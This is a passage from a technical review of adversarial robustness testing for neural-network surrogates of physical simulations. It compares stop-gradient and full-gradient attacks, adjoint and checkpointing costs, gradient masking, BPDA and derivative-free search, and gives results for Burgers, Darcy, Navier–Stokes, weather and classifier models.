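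A larger budget makes no difference here. With a budget of 10 and small steps, the attack settles near (1.67, 0.17), where the surrogate and solver agree exactly. The error is zero, so g_F is also zero and the search stops. A fixed-label search would continue to the edge of the budget and, by chance, reach an error of about 2.5. Recomputing the solver's answer without including its derivative can therefore make a search worse.

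### Tests on Burgers' equation and Darcy flow

Sun ran both kinds of search on the same surrogates and inputs, for 100 steps each, and measured the surrogates' errors against the solver at the perturbed inputs. The figures below are mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁴ for Burgers, averaged over 50 inputs, and error norms for Darcy, averaged over 20.

| System and budget | Stop-gradient | Full gradient | Ratio |
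|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| Burgers, 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.73 | 3.0 |
| Burgers, 1 | 0.85 | 7.09 | 8.3 |
| Darcy, 100 flips | 0.019 | 0.048 | 2.6 |
| Darcy, 437 flips | 0.019 | 0.077 | 4.1 |
| Darcy, 875 flips | 0.023 | 0.087 | 3.8 |

The clean error for Burgers is 1.02, so on average the stop-gradient attack found inputs where the surrogate was more accurate than at the original ones. The error after the attack fell as the budget grew, as it did with the fixed-label search. For Darcy flow at 437 flips, the attack lowered the mean squared error from 0.63 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.54 × 10⁻⁷.

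The fixed-label search did slightly better than the stop-gradient search at every Burgers budget (0.89 against 0.85 at the largest), even though only the stop-gradient search keeps its answers up to date. Each fixed-label step also took about one nineteenth of the time.

The second version of the two-input example suggests an explanation. At five Burgers inputs, Sun computed the input direction that the surrogate magnifies most and the one that the solver magnifies most. The two are almost the same, with an average cosine of 0.996. The maximum magnification of a small perturbation averaged 3.90 for the surrogate and 4.10 for the solver. If the two outputs also move in the same direction, a step that increases the surrogate's output increases the solver's by about 5% more, and an existing error shrinks. The solver was also more sensitive than the surrogate for Darcy flow, by a factor of 2.7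 over 25 inputs. This explanation is local and linear, and Sun did not evaluate the sign condition along the attacks themselves.

The problem can get worse as surrogates improve. In a more viscous version of Burgers' equation, where the surrogate follows the solver more closely, the surrogate and solver each magnify their most sensitive direction by a factor of about 1.4. The difference of their Jacobians magnifies any direction by at most 0.037. The useful signal for the attack is in that small difference, but the stop-gradient direction consists almost entirely of the response the two share. The directions in which they disagree also have much finer spatial structure. Half the energy of the leading one lies above the 80th Fourier mode, while for the most sensitive directions of the surrogate and solver the halfway point is the first mode.

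A DeepONet, another type of network, behaved differently on the same viscous equation. Its most sensitive direction had a cosine of only 0.125 with the solver's, but 0.985 with the leading direction of the error. Following such a surrogate's own sensitivity should therefore lead towards its errors. But Sun reports that only the solver-referenced objective maximised the error in the DeepONet attacks, so agreement at a single point is only a rough guide to a whole search.

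### Leaving out part of the solver

For Navier–Stokes, a search can omit some of the solver's derivatives and keep others. Sun's surrogate takes the initial vorticity field and the next nine fields, which the solver computes, and predicts the ten that follow. The test scores only the last of these ten. When an attack perturbs the initial field, the solver therefore changes both the other nine input fields and the target.

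The table gives the mean discrepancy over 20 inputs after 50 steps. "Omitted" means that the search used the solver's values for those fields but treated them as constants.

| Treatment of the nine input fields | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 | Budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All derivatives kept | 126.8 | 186.7 | 276.8 | 324.6 |
| Fields 1–5 omitted | 120.5 | 175.9 | 263.0 | 329.9 |
| Fields 6–9 omitted | 74.3 | 95.8 | 157.7 | 305.5 |
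| Fields 1–5 approximated, 6–9 omitted | 70.0 | 88.7 | 139.3 | 262.3 |

The later input fields matter most. Omitting fields 6 to 9 made the error found 41% to 49% lower at the three smaller budgets, while omitting fields 1 to 5 made it only 5% or 6% lower. This is probably because the surrogate relies mainly on the most recent fields.

At the largest budget, the search without fields 1 to 5 did slightly better than the full gradient. The means differ by only 1.6%, much less than the spread between inputs, but the full gradient found the largest error on only 3 of the 20 inputs, compared with all 20 at the smallest budget. The gradient gives the best direction only for a very short step. Over 50 longer steps on a curved surface, a search that follows less accurate directions can reach a higher maximum. Sun therefore describes the advantage of the full gradient as an empirical trend, not a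 guarantee. A tester with enough time can run both searches and report the larger error.

Leaving out these fields saved no time. All four searches took between 7.1 and 7.4 seconds per step, because each still had to differentiate the solver to obtain the target's derivative.

### Time, memory and checkpointing

Leaving out the solver's derivative altogether gives larger savings. Sun measured time per step and peak memory for each system. Memory figures are comparable only within a row.

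| System and batch | Stop-gradient | Full gradient | Full gradient with checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 50 inputs | 0.17 s, 0.35 GiB | 0.63 s, 3.4 GiB | 0.79 s, 0.47 GiB |
| Darcy, 20 inputs | 0.055 s, 3.9 GiB | 0.078 s, 3.9 GiB | not needed |
| Navier–Stokes, 1 input | 1.9 s, 5.1 GiB | 7.2 s, 20.7 GiB | 8.3 s, 5.3 GiB |

For the two time-dependent systems, the full-gradient attack takes almost four times as long as the stop-gradient attack. A tester could use the time saved for more steps or restarts, but there is little reason to expect that to help for Burgers, since the average error fell during the search.

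Memory is often the harder limit. The 4,001 Navier–Stokes fields that the backward sweep needs occupy about 1 GiB on a 256 by 256 grid, not counting the solver's intermediate results. On a three-dimensional grid with 256 points along each side, the same number of fields would take about 250 GiB.

Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the states. During the backward sweep, the program restarts the solver from the nearest stored state, recomputes one segment of the run, differentiates it and discards it. With N time steps and K stored states, each segment has about N/K steps, so the memory needed is roughly proportional to

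K + N/K,

which is smallest when K is the square root of N. For 4,000 steps, that means about 63 stored states and segments of about 63 steps, or some 126 states in memory at once instead of 4,000. This count ignores the different sizes of the temporary arrays, and in Sun's tests segments of 20 steps were fastest. Checkpointing cut the memory for Navier–Stokes by about three quarters and added 16% to the time. It does not approximate the gradient: in a check on Burgers' equation, the results with and without it were identical. A 50-step attack on one Navier–Stokes input then takes about seven minutes.

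Darcy flow needs no checkpointing because it has no time steps. The solver finds the pressure u from a linear system Au = f, where the matrix A depends on the material map. To differentiate e · u, the program solves one more system with the same matrix, Aλ = e. The derivative with respect to the material value at point i is −λ · (∂A/∂aᵢ)u. This extra solve replaces a separate solve for every point of the map, so the full gradient adds only about 40% to the time per step.

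### Using an existing adjoint, or an approximate one

Many scientific codes already have an adjoint, written for fitting a simulation to measurements. Sun points out that such an adjoint can supply the missing term even if a neural-network library cannot differentiate the solver. The tester gives it the surrogate's current prediction, û = F(x), in place of the measurements and asks for the gradient of the misfit

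½‖R(z) − û‖²

at z = x, with û held fixed. The result is J_Rᵀ(R(x) − F(x)), which is −g_R. Adding the surrogate's own term g_F gives the full gradient. The adjoint has to cover the input that the attack perturbs. One that gives the sensitivity of drag to the shape of a wing, for example, may not give the derivative with respect to an initial velocity field.

If only an approximate derivative is available, its error has to be small compared with the full gradient, not with the solver's term. Let g̃ be the approximation to g_R. The search then follows g_F − g̃, and its inner product with the full gradient is certain to be positive if

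‖g̃ − g_R‖ < ‖g_F − g_R‖.

For an accurate surrogate the right-hand side is small, so the approximation has to be good to meet the condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and a crude derivative can be much better than none. In the original two-input example, suppose the tester takes exact answers from the good solver but derivatives from the coarse solver, 7δ₁ − δ₂. The search then follows the direction (3, 2) and ends at an error of 1.21. This is four times the error that the stop-gradient attack finds, even though the derivative's error is larger than the full gradient.

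A learned model could supply such a derivative. *Adjoint Sensitivities of Chaotic Flows without Adjoint Solvers* (2024) trains a recurrent network on a chaotic system and uses the network's adjoint to compute sensitivities to the system's parameters. An attack would need sensitivities to the input instead. If the network had the same faults as the surrogate, it would also cancel the differences that the search is meant to find.

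Without any adjoint, a tester can still check whether a stop-gradient step points the right way. The inner product in the sign condition can be rewritten as

g_F · g_R = (J_R g_F) · e,

and J_R g_F is the solver's response to a small change along g_F. One extra solve at x + ηg_F, with η small, gives that response as [R(x + ηg_F) − R(x)]/η.

### When the surrogate's own sensitivity is a good guide

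In the turbulence study by Dai and colleagues, the directions that the surrogate and the solver amplify most were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.004. That alone proves little, because a velocity field on their grid has more than six million values, and two unrelated directions in so large a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The amplification factors are more informative. Over one step, the surrogate multiplied a perturbation along its most sensitive direction by 2.86, whereas the largest factor the team found for the solver was 1.036.

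By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two responses along the surrogate's most sensitive direction is then at least 2.86 − 1.04 = 1.82 times the perturbation. The attacks in the study used perturbations of 5% of the size of the flow, so a perturbation in that direction would change the error by about 9% of the size of the flow, compared with a clean one-step error of about 5%. This is only an estimate, because the team measured the factors with perturbations of 0.1%, and the solver may have a more sensitive direction that they did not find. But it shows why a search without the solver can find real errors in this surrogate, which amplifies perturbations that the flow does not.

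Omitting the solver's derivative does less harm when the solver's response is weak, as it is in Dai and colleagues' case. Their surrogate predicts one short step, a twentieth of a turnover time, during which the true flow hardly amplifies perturbations. Sun's surrogates predict the end of a whole run, by which time the solver's response is strong and an accurate surrogate has to reproduce it.

In the study's training comparison (76 steps before failure against 45), the rival search for the largest one-step error was itself a stop-gradient attack. The comparison therefore does not test the full gradient, which the team could not have used because their solver is not differentiable. Their own search also combined three objectives. Used alone, maximising the surrogate's amplification and maximising its violations of physical laws each led to 53 steps. The objective that made predictions stop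 changing led to only 10, fewer than the model's 13 before further training. Each figure comes from one training run and measures training benefit, not worst-case error.

Sun compared training with stop-gradient and full-gradient attacks on Burgers' equation. After equal training time, the surrogate's average relative error on 50 sets of unfamiliar inputs was 4.0% with stop-gradient attacks and 2.3% with full-gradient attacks. Training with attacks on the output change gave 4.3%.

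### Long chaotic runs

In a chaotic system, the solver's derivative can become too large to use. The adjoint carries a sensitivity vector p backwards through the run. *Per Astronomix ad Astra* (2026), which describes a differentiable solver for astrophysical flows, gives its growth over a run of length T as

‖p(0)‖ ~ exp(λT) ‖p(T)‖,

where λ is the rate at which nearby states separate. The flow itself stays bounded, because nonlinear effects limit how large a disturbance can grow. The adjoint equation is linear and has no such limit.

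For turbulence, Dai and colleagues measured a growth rate of a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times. At that rate, the gradient grows by a factor of about 77 over five turnover times and about 6,000 over ten. The gradient over ten turnover times is still the correct derivative at that point, but it predicts the effect only of steps far smaller than 0.1%. For a 0.1% change in the starting state, it implies a change in the final state six times the size of the flow, which is impossible.

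Experiments on simpler systems show the same growth. *Amortized Reparametrization* (2023) computes adjoint gradients for the three parameters of the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with three variables, and finds them unusable for runs of 50 and 100 seconds. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) finds that the variance of the gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps in rigid-body simulations. Averaging over random samples reduces the variance too slowly to offset this growth.

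Scaling every step to a fixed length prevents the search from jumping too far but does not correct its direction. Over a long run, g_R can become much larger than g_F, and the search then mostly follows the solver's sensitivity to its starting state. It will find large discrepancies, but almost any perturbation would produce them, whether the surrogate is good or poor.

A stop-gradient attack avoids the solver's exploding derivative, but the surrogate's derivative can also explode if the surrogate makes a long forecast by repeated short steps, because the gradient then passes through a chain of the surrogate's own Jacobians. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows that the adjoint of a neural network trained on the Lorenz system grows exponentially with the length of the run.

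The practical remedy is to attack forecasts short enough that the gradient stays accurate over a step of useful size. Sun's Navier–Stokes runs were short enough, even with 4,000 solver steps. At the 20 test inputs, the surrogate's largest amplification was between 52 and 132, and following the full gradient raised the error considerably. In several attacks, Sun averaged the gradient over successive steps, which made the error rise more smoothly when the solver's gradient was noisy.

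For longer forecasts, the tester can attack a long-run average, such as the mean energy, instead of the state at one moment. This needs a different kind of derivative. *Backpropagation in hyperbolic chaos via adjoint shadowing* (2022) explains that the conventional adjoint works only for stable systems or short times, and develops an alternative for long-time averages in a class of chaotic systems. It also says that gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's size, has no good mathematical justification and does not always work.

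### Molecular energies

For models that predict a molecule's energy, the missing derivative often comes with the answer. Let Ê(r) be the network's energy for atoms at positions r, and E(r) the reference energy. The gradient of half the squared error is

(Ê − E)(∇Ê − ∇E).

The reference force on the atoms is −∇E, the negative gradient of the energy. Quantum-chemistry programs usually compute forces as well as energies, so the full gradient needs no separate adjoint code. Sun proposes this use but has not tested it, and notes that repeated reference calculations would still take a lot of computation.

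Suppose the network's energy is 20 meV too high, and stretching a bond raises the network's energy by 3.0 eV per ångström and the reference energy by 3.2. A stop-gradient step stretches the bond because that raises the network's energy. After 0.01 Å, the network's energy has risen by 30 meV and the reference energy by 32, so the error has fallen to 18 meV. The full gradient includes the reference force and has the opposite sign, so following it shortens the bond. Shortening the bond by 0.01 Å raises the error to 22 meV.

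Numerical error in the reference forces could remove this advantage. The search direction depends on the difference between the network's forces and the reference forces, and for the best models that difference is smaller than the numerical error that Kuryla and colleagues found in some published datasets. If the solver's settings were as loose as those used for these datasets, the search could follow errors in the reference forces instead of errors in the network. A full-gradient attack on a good model therefore needs stricter settings than those used for many training sets.

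Attacking the force error also requires the derivative of the reference forces with respect to the atomic positions, J_R. This matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so J_Rᵀe equals J_R e, where e is the current force error. The tester can therefore estimate the solver's term by moving the atoms a small distance along e and calculating the reference forces once more.

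## Gradients missing inside the tested model

A full-gradient attack follows g_F − g_R, the surrogate's term minus the solver's. A neural-network library usually computes the surrogate's term automatically. But some surrogates contain steps that the library can't differentiate, or whose derivative is correct but useless for guiding the search. The attack then stalls even if the solver has a perfect adjoint. The error it finds is still a valid lower bound, but it may be small because the search failed rather than because the surrogate is accurate.

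### How a gradient disappears

Rounding is the simplest case. If a program rounds sensor readings before passing them to a network, its output becomes a step function of the readings, whose derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Table lookups and thresholds have the same effect. Suppose the surrogate in the two-input example rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.001. Automatic differentiation then returns g_F = 0, so the attack uses only the solver's term and moves in the direction (−10, 1). It ends near (−0.995, 0.0995) with an error of 0.30, although the largest error within the budget is still about 2.1.

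Saturated layers cause a similar loss of gradient. The tanh function, common in neural networks, levels off at 1 for large inputs. Its slope is 1 at zero but only 0.00018 at 5. At 10, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the slope, 1 − tanh², gives exactly zero.

Discrete inputs can't be changed by small amounts. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers of three-dimensional shapes stored as grids of filled and empty cells. The attack keeps a real-valued copy of the perturbation and a copy rounded to 0 or 1. Each step computes the gradient at the rounded copy, adds it to the real-valued copy and rounds again. If a cell's real value is 0.45 and each step adds 0.02, its rounded value changes from 0 to 1 on the third step. With only the rounded copy, every step would return the cell to 0.

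Some surrogates draw random numbers, so each gradient reflects only one draw. Averaging gradients over several draws gives a steadier direction. Randomness also biases the score if a tester reports the largest error from many draws. If the error at some input has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws, the largest of 50 draws will typically be about 7.2. Scoring the final input on fresh draws avoids this bias.

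The derivative of a long iterative computation is a product of many factors, so it can vanish as well as explode. If each step multiplies the sensitivity by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps.

Researchers first studied these problems in image classifiers. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though inputs that make the model fail may exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The masking in those defences came from their design, but in a scientific model it is more likely to be a by-product of ordinary engineering.

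### Approximating only the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step that lacks a useful derivative with a similar function that has one. For rounding, the natural replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

In the rounded two-input example, BPDA restores the surrogate's gradient to (10, 1). Subtracting the solver's gradient, (10, −1), leaves (0, 2), and the attack reaches (0, 1), where the error is 2.1.

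The replacement can be crude when the correct answer is a fixed label, because the attack only needs a direction that roughly increases the model's loss. A solver-referenced attack needs a more accurate replacement, whose error must be small compared with the full gradient, just as it must be for an approximate solver derivative.

Keeping the forward pass intact also matters, because a search on a modified model finds inputs that make that model fail, and the real model may handle them well. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Sometimes, however, the real forward pass is too long to run and differentiate at every step.

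### A weather model with a shortened sampler

GenCast, Google's weather model, is a diffusion model. To predict the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two most recent states. It then feeds the prediction back in to predict another 12 hours ahead. A two-day forecast therefore takes 160 denoising steps, and Imgrund and colleagues judged that differentiating through all of them would take too much computation.

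Their search uses a shorter sampler. For each 12-hour step it draws two noise levels at random, one from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the cleaner half. It denoises from the first level to the second and then to zero, which makes 8 denoising steps for the two-day forecast. The search differentiates this short chain exactly, but unlike BPDA it changes the forward pass as well as the gradient. It draws new noise levels at each of the 50 attack steps to avoid adapting to one pair of levels.

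For scoring, the team used the median of a five-member GenCast ensemble. This suggests they ran the normal 40-step sampler, although they don't state the number of denoising steps.

The new attack was compared with two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, which use a single noise level. The goal was to push the forecast at a chosen place as far from normal as an extreme event would, while raising the noise in the input by at most 0.25%. The new attack reached this threshold with an average noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rainfall. Within the 0.25% limit, DP-Attacker reached the threshold only for temperature, and AdvDM did not reach it for any of the three variables.

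The earlier attacks may differ from the new one in other ways too, so a second experiment gives better evidence about the gradient. On 200 targets, the team changed parts of their own attack and measured how much of the original deviation it still achieved:

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noise levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One noise level | 59% | 72% | 34% |
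| Two levels, simpler update rule | 89% | 93% | 54% |

A tester using the one-level version would have found between a third and three quarters of the deviation found with the two-level version. The two-level figures may also be too low, because two steps only roughly approximate 40.

As in the other attacks on weather models, these figures measure how far the forecast moved towards a chosen event, not how much of that movement is GenCast's own error. The team did not run a physics-based model from the altered states.

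### Classifiers with a fitting loop inside

An implicit neural representation stores an image as a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Some classifiers take this network's weights as input instead of the pixels. To classify a new image, the program must first fit a network to it, so classification includes a whole training run. The correct label stays fixed, so the effect of the missing gradient is easier to isolate than in a physical system.

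Shor and colleagues studied a version with ten fitting steps, few enough to differentiate exactly. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly after the attack. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, accuracy is 97.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 89.1% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

| Search method | MNIST, 4/256 | MNIST, 32/256 | Fashion, 4/256 | Fashion, 32/256 |
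|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient through all ten steps | 94.9 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 |
| Gradient in segments of five steps | 93.9 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 34.1 |
| Implicit differentiation | 95.7 | 91.9 | 82.6 | 69.0 |
| Auto-Attack | 96.8 | 44.0 | 80.8 | 5.0 |
| BPDA | 9.5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

The exact gradient did worse than the version cut into segments, so an exact derivative does not guarantee a good search. The team attributes this result to gradients that vanish over the fitting steps. At the larger budget, both versions did much worse than Auto-Attack, a standard set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients.

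Implicit differentiation avoids going through the steps at all. If the fit has reached a minimum of its loss ℓ, then ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x) = 0, where θ is the fitted weights and x the image. This condition must still hold after a small change dx, so the weights change by

dθ = −H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x) dx,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to θ. The memory needed doesn't grow with the number of fitting steps. But a fit that stops after ten steps has usually not reached a minimum, so the formula describes a point where the real program never arrives. Scientific surrogates with an iterative solver inside have the same problem if the solver stops early.

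The low accuracies under BPDA should be read with some caution. An attack normally does little damage at a small budget and drives accuracy towards zero at a large one. Here an eightfold increase in the budget lowers MNIST accuracy only from 9.5% to 7.6%, and both values are close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The identity function also can't replace the fitting loop without some further mapping, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the fitted representation has 512 numbers. Running unperturbed images through the same code would show whether something other than the perturbation is lowering the accuracy.

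*Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (2026) studies systems that need about 5,000 steps to fit weights to an image. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a stand-in network to predict the fitted weights directly from the image, which makes the whole path from pixels to label differentiable. One of their three stand-ins also learns from derivatives. They make a small change Δθ to the fitted weights, render the image again to find the pixel change Δx, and train the stand-in so that its Jacobian maps Δx back to Δθ. This requires only a rendering, not another 5,000-step fit. Increasing the emphasis on this part of the training made the attacks consistently stronger and left clean accuracy unchanged.

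The team scored the attacks twice, once by passing the perturbed images through the stand-in and once by passing them through the real fitting procedure. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent.

| Classifier | MNIST, stand-in | MNIST, real fit | CIFAR-10, stand-in | CIFAR-10, real fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inr2Vec | 89.0 → 0.0 | 89.6 → 38.2 | 35.1 → 0.5 | 38.3 → 32.7 |
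| DWS | 75.5 → 0.0 | 88.5 → 21.6 | 39.6 → 0.4 | 36.6 → 35.0 |
| NFN | 90.8 → 0.2 | 92.2 → 67.4 | 41.5 → 0.2 | 47.6 → 42.1 |
| NFT | 98.4 → 0.0 | 99.0 → 48.4 | 48.9 → 0.2 | 57.8 → 44.6 |
| ScaleGMN | 94.8 → 0.0 | 97.7 → 73.8 | 48.6 → 0.3 | 56.0 → 50.5 |

Every classifier fails almost completely when scored on the stand-in. When scored on the real fit, the loss of accuracy ranges from severe (DWS on MNIST) to almost none (DWS on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs). Kim and colleagues conclude from the near-zero accuracies that these classifiers are not robust, and they consider the stand-in setting realistic for an outsider who doesn't know how the fit was initialised. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* earlier found that stronger attacks need the random seed used for the fit. But users of the system get their answers from the real fit, and a tester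 who owns the system knows the seed, so the real-fit accuracies are the ones that describe the classifier. Even these may be too high, because the search was aimed at the stand-in.

Testers can approximate the backward pass if necessary, but they should always score the attack on the unmodified system. The scoring should use the real preprocessing, the full number of sampling or fitting steps, and inputs that the system can actually receive.

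### Searching without gradients

A tester can also do without gradients and simply run the model on many candidate inputs. Roy and colleagues did this for surrogates of a heat exchanger of the kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The input has 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heating at 100 points along the wall. The surrogates predict pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The team compared four architectures:

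- MIMONet joins the encoded inputs and positions together and passes them to one output network.
- NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded positions and then decodes the result.
- S-DeepONet reads the 100 wall values in order with a recurrent network.
- POD-DeepONet predicts how to mix 32 fixed patterns for each output field.

The search method, differential evolution, maintains a population of candidates. Each candidate lists up to k inputs to change (k is 1, 3, 5 or 10) and their new values. To make a new candidate, the algorithm takes the best one so far and adds a scaled difference between two others. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores higher. The method needs no derivatives, and it can choose both which inputs to change and how much to change them.

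The team also ran PGD with 100 steps and random restarts, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the output by more than 30%. The table gives success rates for k = 1 and k = 10.

| Architecture | PGD | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0%, 36% | 12%, 36% |
| NOMAD | 16%, 82% | 12%, 66% |
| S-DeepONet | 8%, 44% | 26%, 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 6%, 6% | 34%, 34% |

The gradient search was better for NOMAD in both columns, but much worse for S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet. On POD-DeepONet, PGD changed the output by only 2% to 6% on average, less than the 5% to 18% from random changes. Roy and colleagues attribute this to flat gradients, saturation and dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and was active during the attack. A tester can remove the effect of dropout by turning it off. Comparing attacks in this way can reveal masking,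 which a later section covers.

Random changes rarely passed the 30% threshold. Their success rate was 0% to 8.7%, compared with 8.6% to 100% for differential evolution in the full test. The comparison is uneven because random sampling had 50 trials per input, while differential evolution could use 6,000 to 60,000.

### What the 37–63% measures

The study's main result is that the error rose from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the architecture. These figures don't measure the same thing. The 1.5% compares the surrogates with fluid simulations. The higher figures are the largest values of

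‖F(x₀ + δ) − F(x₀)‖ / ‖F(x₀)‖,

the change in the surrogate's own output. This is the output-change objective, on which even a perfect surrogate can score well above zero.

The true flow may also have changed considerably. The budget keeps the new value of an input within one standard deviation of its training average, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. An inlet speed of 5.0 metres per second could fall to 4.25, a drop of 15%, and the real velocities in the channel should fall by a similar proportion. Roy and colleagues prove that a surrogate with accurate values and derivatives must share the true system's sensitivity, but their measure counts that sensitivity as vulnerability.

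The attack figures and the clean errors may also be in different units. Successful attacks changed pressure by an average of between 51% and 73%. In physical units, that would be a change of more than 50,000 pascals, but the training pressures span less than 4,000. The attack figures therefore probably refer to rescaled outputs, whereas the clean errors refer to physical units.

Some of the change must still be surrogate error, because the four surrogates respond so differently. S-DeepONet's output changed by up to 62.8%, but the largest change the search found for POD-DeepONet was 37.0%. Their clean predictions are similar, so if 37.0% is close to POD-DeepONet's true maximum, the two surrogates differ by roughly a quarter of the size of the field at S-DeepONet's worst input. At least one of them must then have an error of roughly an eighth of the size of the field. Running the simulator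 at the attacked inputs would show which. One simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, so checking the 20 worst inputs would take 15 to 30 hours.

A follow-up study did use the solver's output at the perturbed input. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, trained a DeepONet on Burgers' equation and used differential evolution to place a smooth bump in the starting state. The error rose from 3.27% to 12.15%, a factor of 3.7. Apart from the solver's own inaccuracy, this is real surrogate error, but it comes from a single training run on a much simpler problem.

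The same study reports that its best defence lowered the clean error to 1.21% and the error under attack to 0.83%. The attack budget allows a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged. So if both averages cover the same test inputs and use the same divisor, the search found smaller errors on average than it would have by leaving the inputs unchanged, and the true worst-case error is at least 1.21%.

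### Counting evaluations

The number of model runs needed determines whether a search without exact gradients is practical. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) analyses several ways to estimate a gradient from function values alone, including finite differences and averages over random directions. It derives how many samples are enough for each method to make reliable progress, though for the random methods this is guaranteed only with a certain probability.

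Central differences raise and lower each input in turn, so d inputs take 2d evaluations. Random-direction estimates do the same along m random directions, using 2m evaluations. If the directions are perpendicular to each other, they capture on average a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d).

| Method | 102 inputs | 256 by 256 field |
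|---|---|---|
| Central differences, per step | 204 | 131,072 |
| 100 random directions, per step | 200 (cosine 0.99) | 200 (cosine 0.04) |
| Differential evolution, whole search | 6,000 for k = 1, 60,000 for k = 10 | depends on how many values may change |

With a cosine of 0.04, a short step raises the objective only 4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the rough step takes 655 times fewer evaluations, so the gain per evaluation is about 26 times as large. Many rough steps can therefore be better than a few exact ones, although most of each rough step uses up the budget without raising the error.

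Differential evolution was practical for the heat exchanger because each candidate changed at most ten inputs. Roy and colleagues used 20 candidates for every number the search had to choose. At that ratio, searching over all 65,536 values of a 256 by 256 field would need about 1.3 million candidates per generation.

These counts are manageable when each evaluation is a run of a fast surrogate. In the heat-exchanger study, a run takes about 2 milliseconds, so a central-difference gradient takes less than half a second. But a solver-referenced search also needs a solve for every candidate. At 45 to 90 minutes per solve, the 6,000 evaluations of the smallest search would take six months to a year on one machine. For Navier–Stokes, a solve takes about two seconds. One central-difference step on a 256 by 256 grid would therefore take three days, compared with about seven seconds for Sun's full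 gradient.

A tester can often avoid this by computing the two terms of the gradient with different methods. If only the surrogate has a broken derivative, the tester can still get the solver's term from the solver's adjoint and estimate the surrogate's term by applying finite differences to the surrogate alone.

The size of the finite difference matters. In the rounded two-input example, the surrogate's slope along δ₁ should be 10. Moving δ₁ by 0.0001 each way usually crosses no rounding boundary and gives a slope of 0, but occasionally crosses one and gives 50. Moving it by 0.01 each way crosses 20 boundaries and gives 10. A larger difference also reduces the effect of random noise in the outputs, but it smooths out any real curvature. The tester should therefore try several sizes and check that the estimate is stable.

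## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

An attack may find only low error because the surrogate is accurate for every input within the budget, or because the search missed the inputs where the surrogate fails. A tester cannot measure the search gap directly, because that would require knowing the worst-case error. But the tester can check for results that a successful search could not produce, and run other searches to see whether they find larger errors.

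### Results that reveal a failed search

The simplest check is to repeat the attack at several budgets. The worst-case error can't fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the error found does fall, the search at the larger budget has underestimated the worst-case error by at least the size of the fall.

This argument requires the same test inputs, solver and scoring objective at every budget. The solver doesn't have to be accurate, because enlarging the set of allowed inputs can't reduce the largest discrepancy from any fixed reference.

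The table gives mean squared errors for Burgers' equation from Sun, in units of 10⁻⁴. The clean error is 1.02.

| Search | Budget 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Dictionary of 200 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Solver, full gradient | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.73 | 4.50 | 7.09 |

The output-change search fails the test, as do the fixed-label and stop-gradient searches. The fall in its error shows only that the output-change search missed about 0.04 of error at the largest budget, but comparison with the full-gradient search shows that it missed more than 6. The dictionary search passes because its error rises at every budget, yet at the largest budget it finds less than a quarter of the error that the full-gradient search finds. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a search works. A flat curve is ambiguous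 because the largest error may lie within the smallest budget.

A tester can also start each search from the best input found at the next smaller budget and keep that input as a candidate. This improves the lower bound but prevents the curve from ever falling, so the tester should first run the searches independently.

A second check is to compare the error under attack with the clean error. The unperturbed input lies within every budget, so no attack should end with an error below the clean one. The output-change search ended below it on average at all five budgets. Comparing input by input is better than comparing averages, because an average above the clean error can hide inputs where the attack made the surrogate more accurate.

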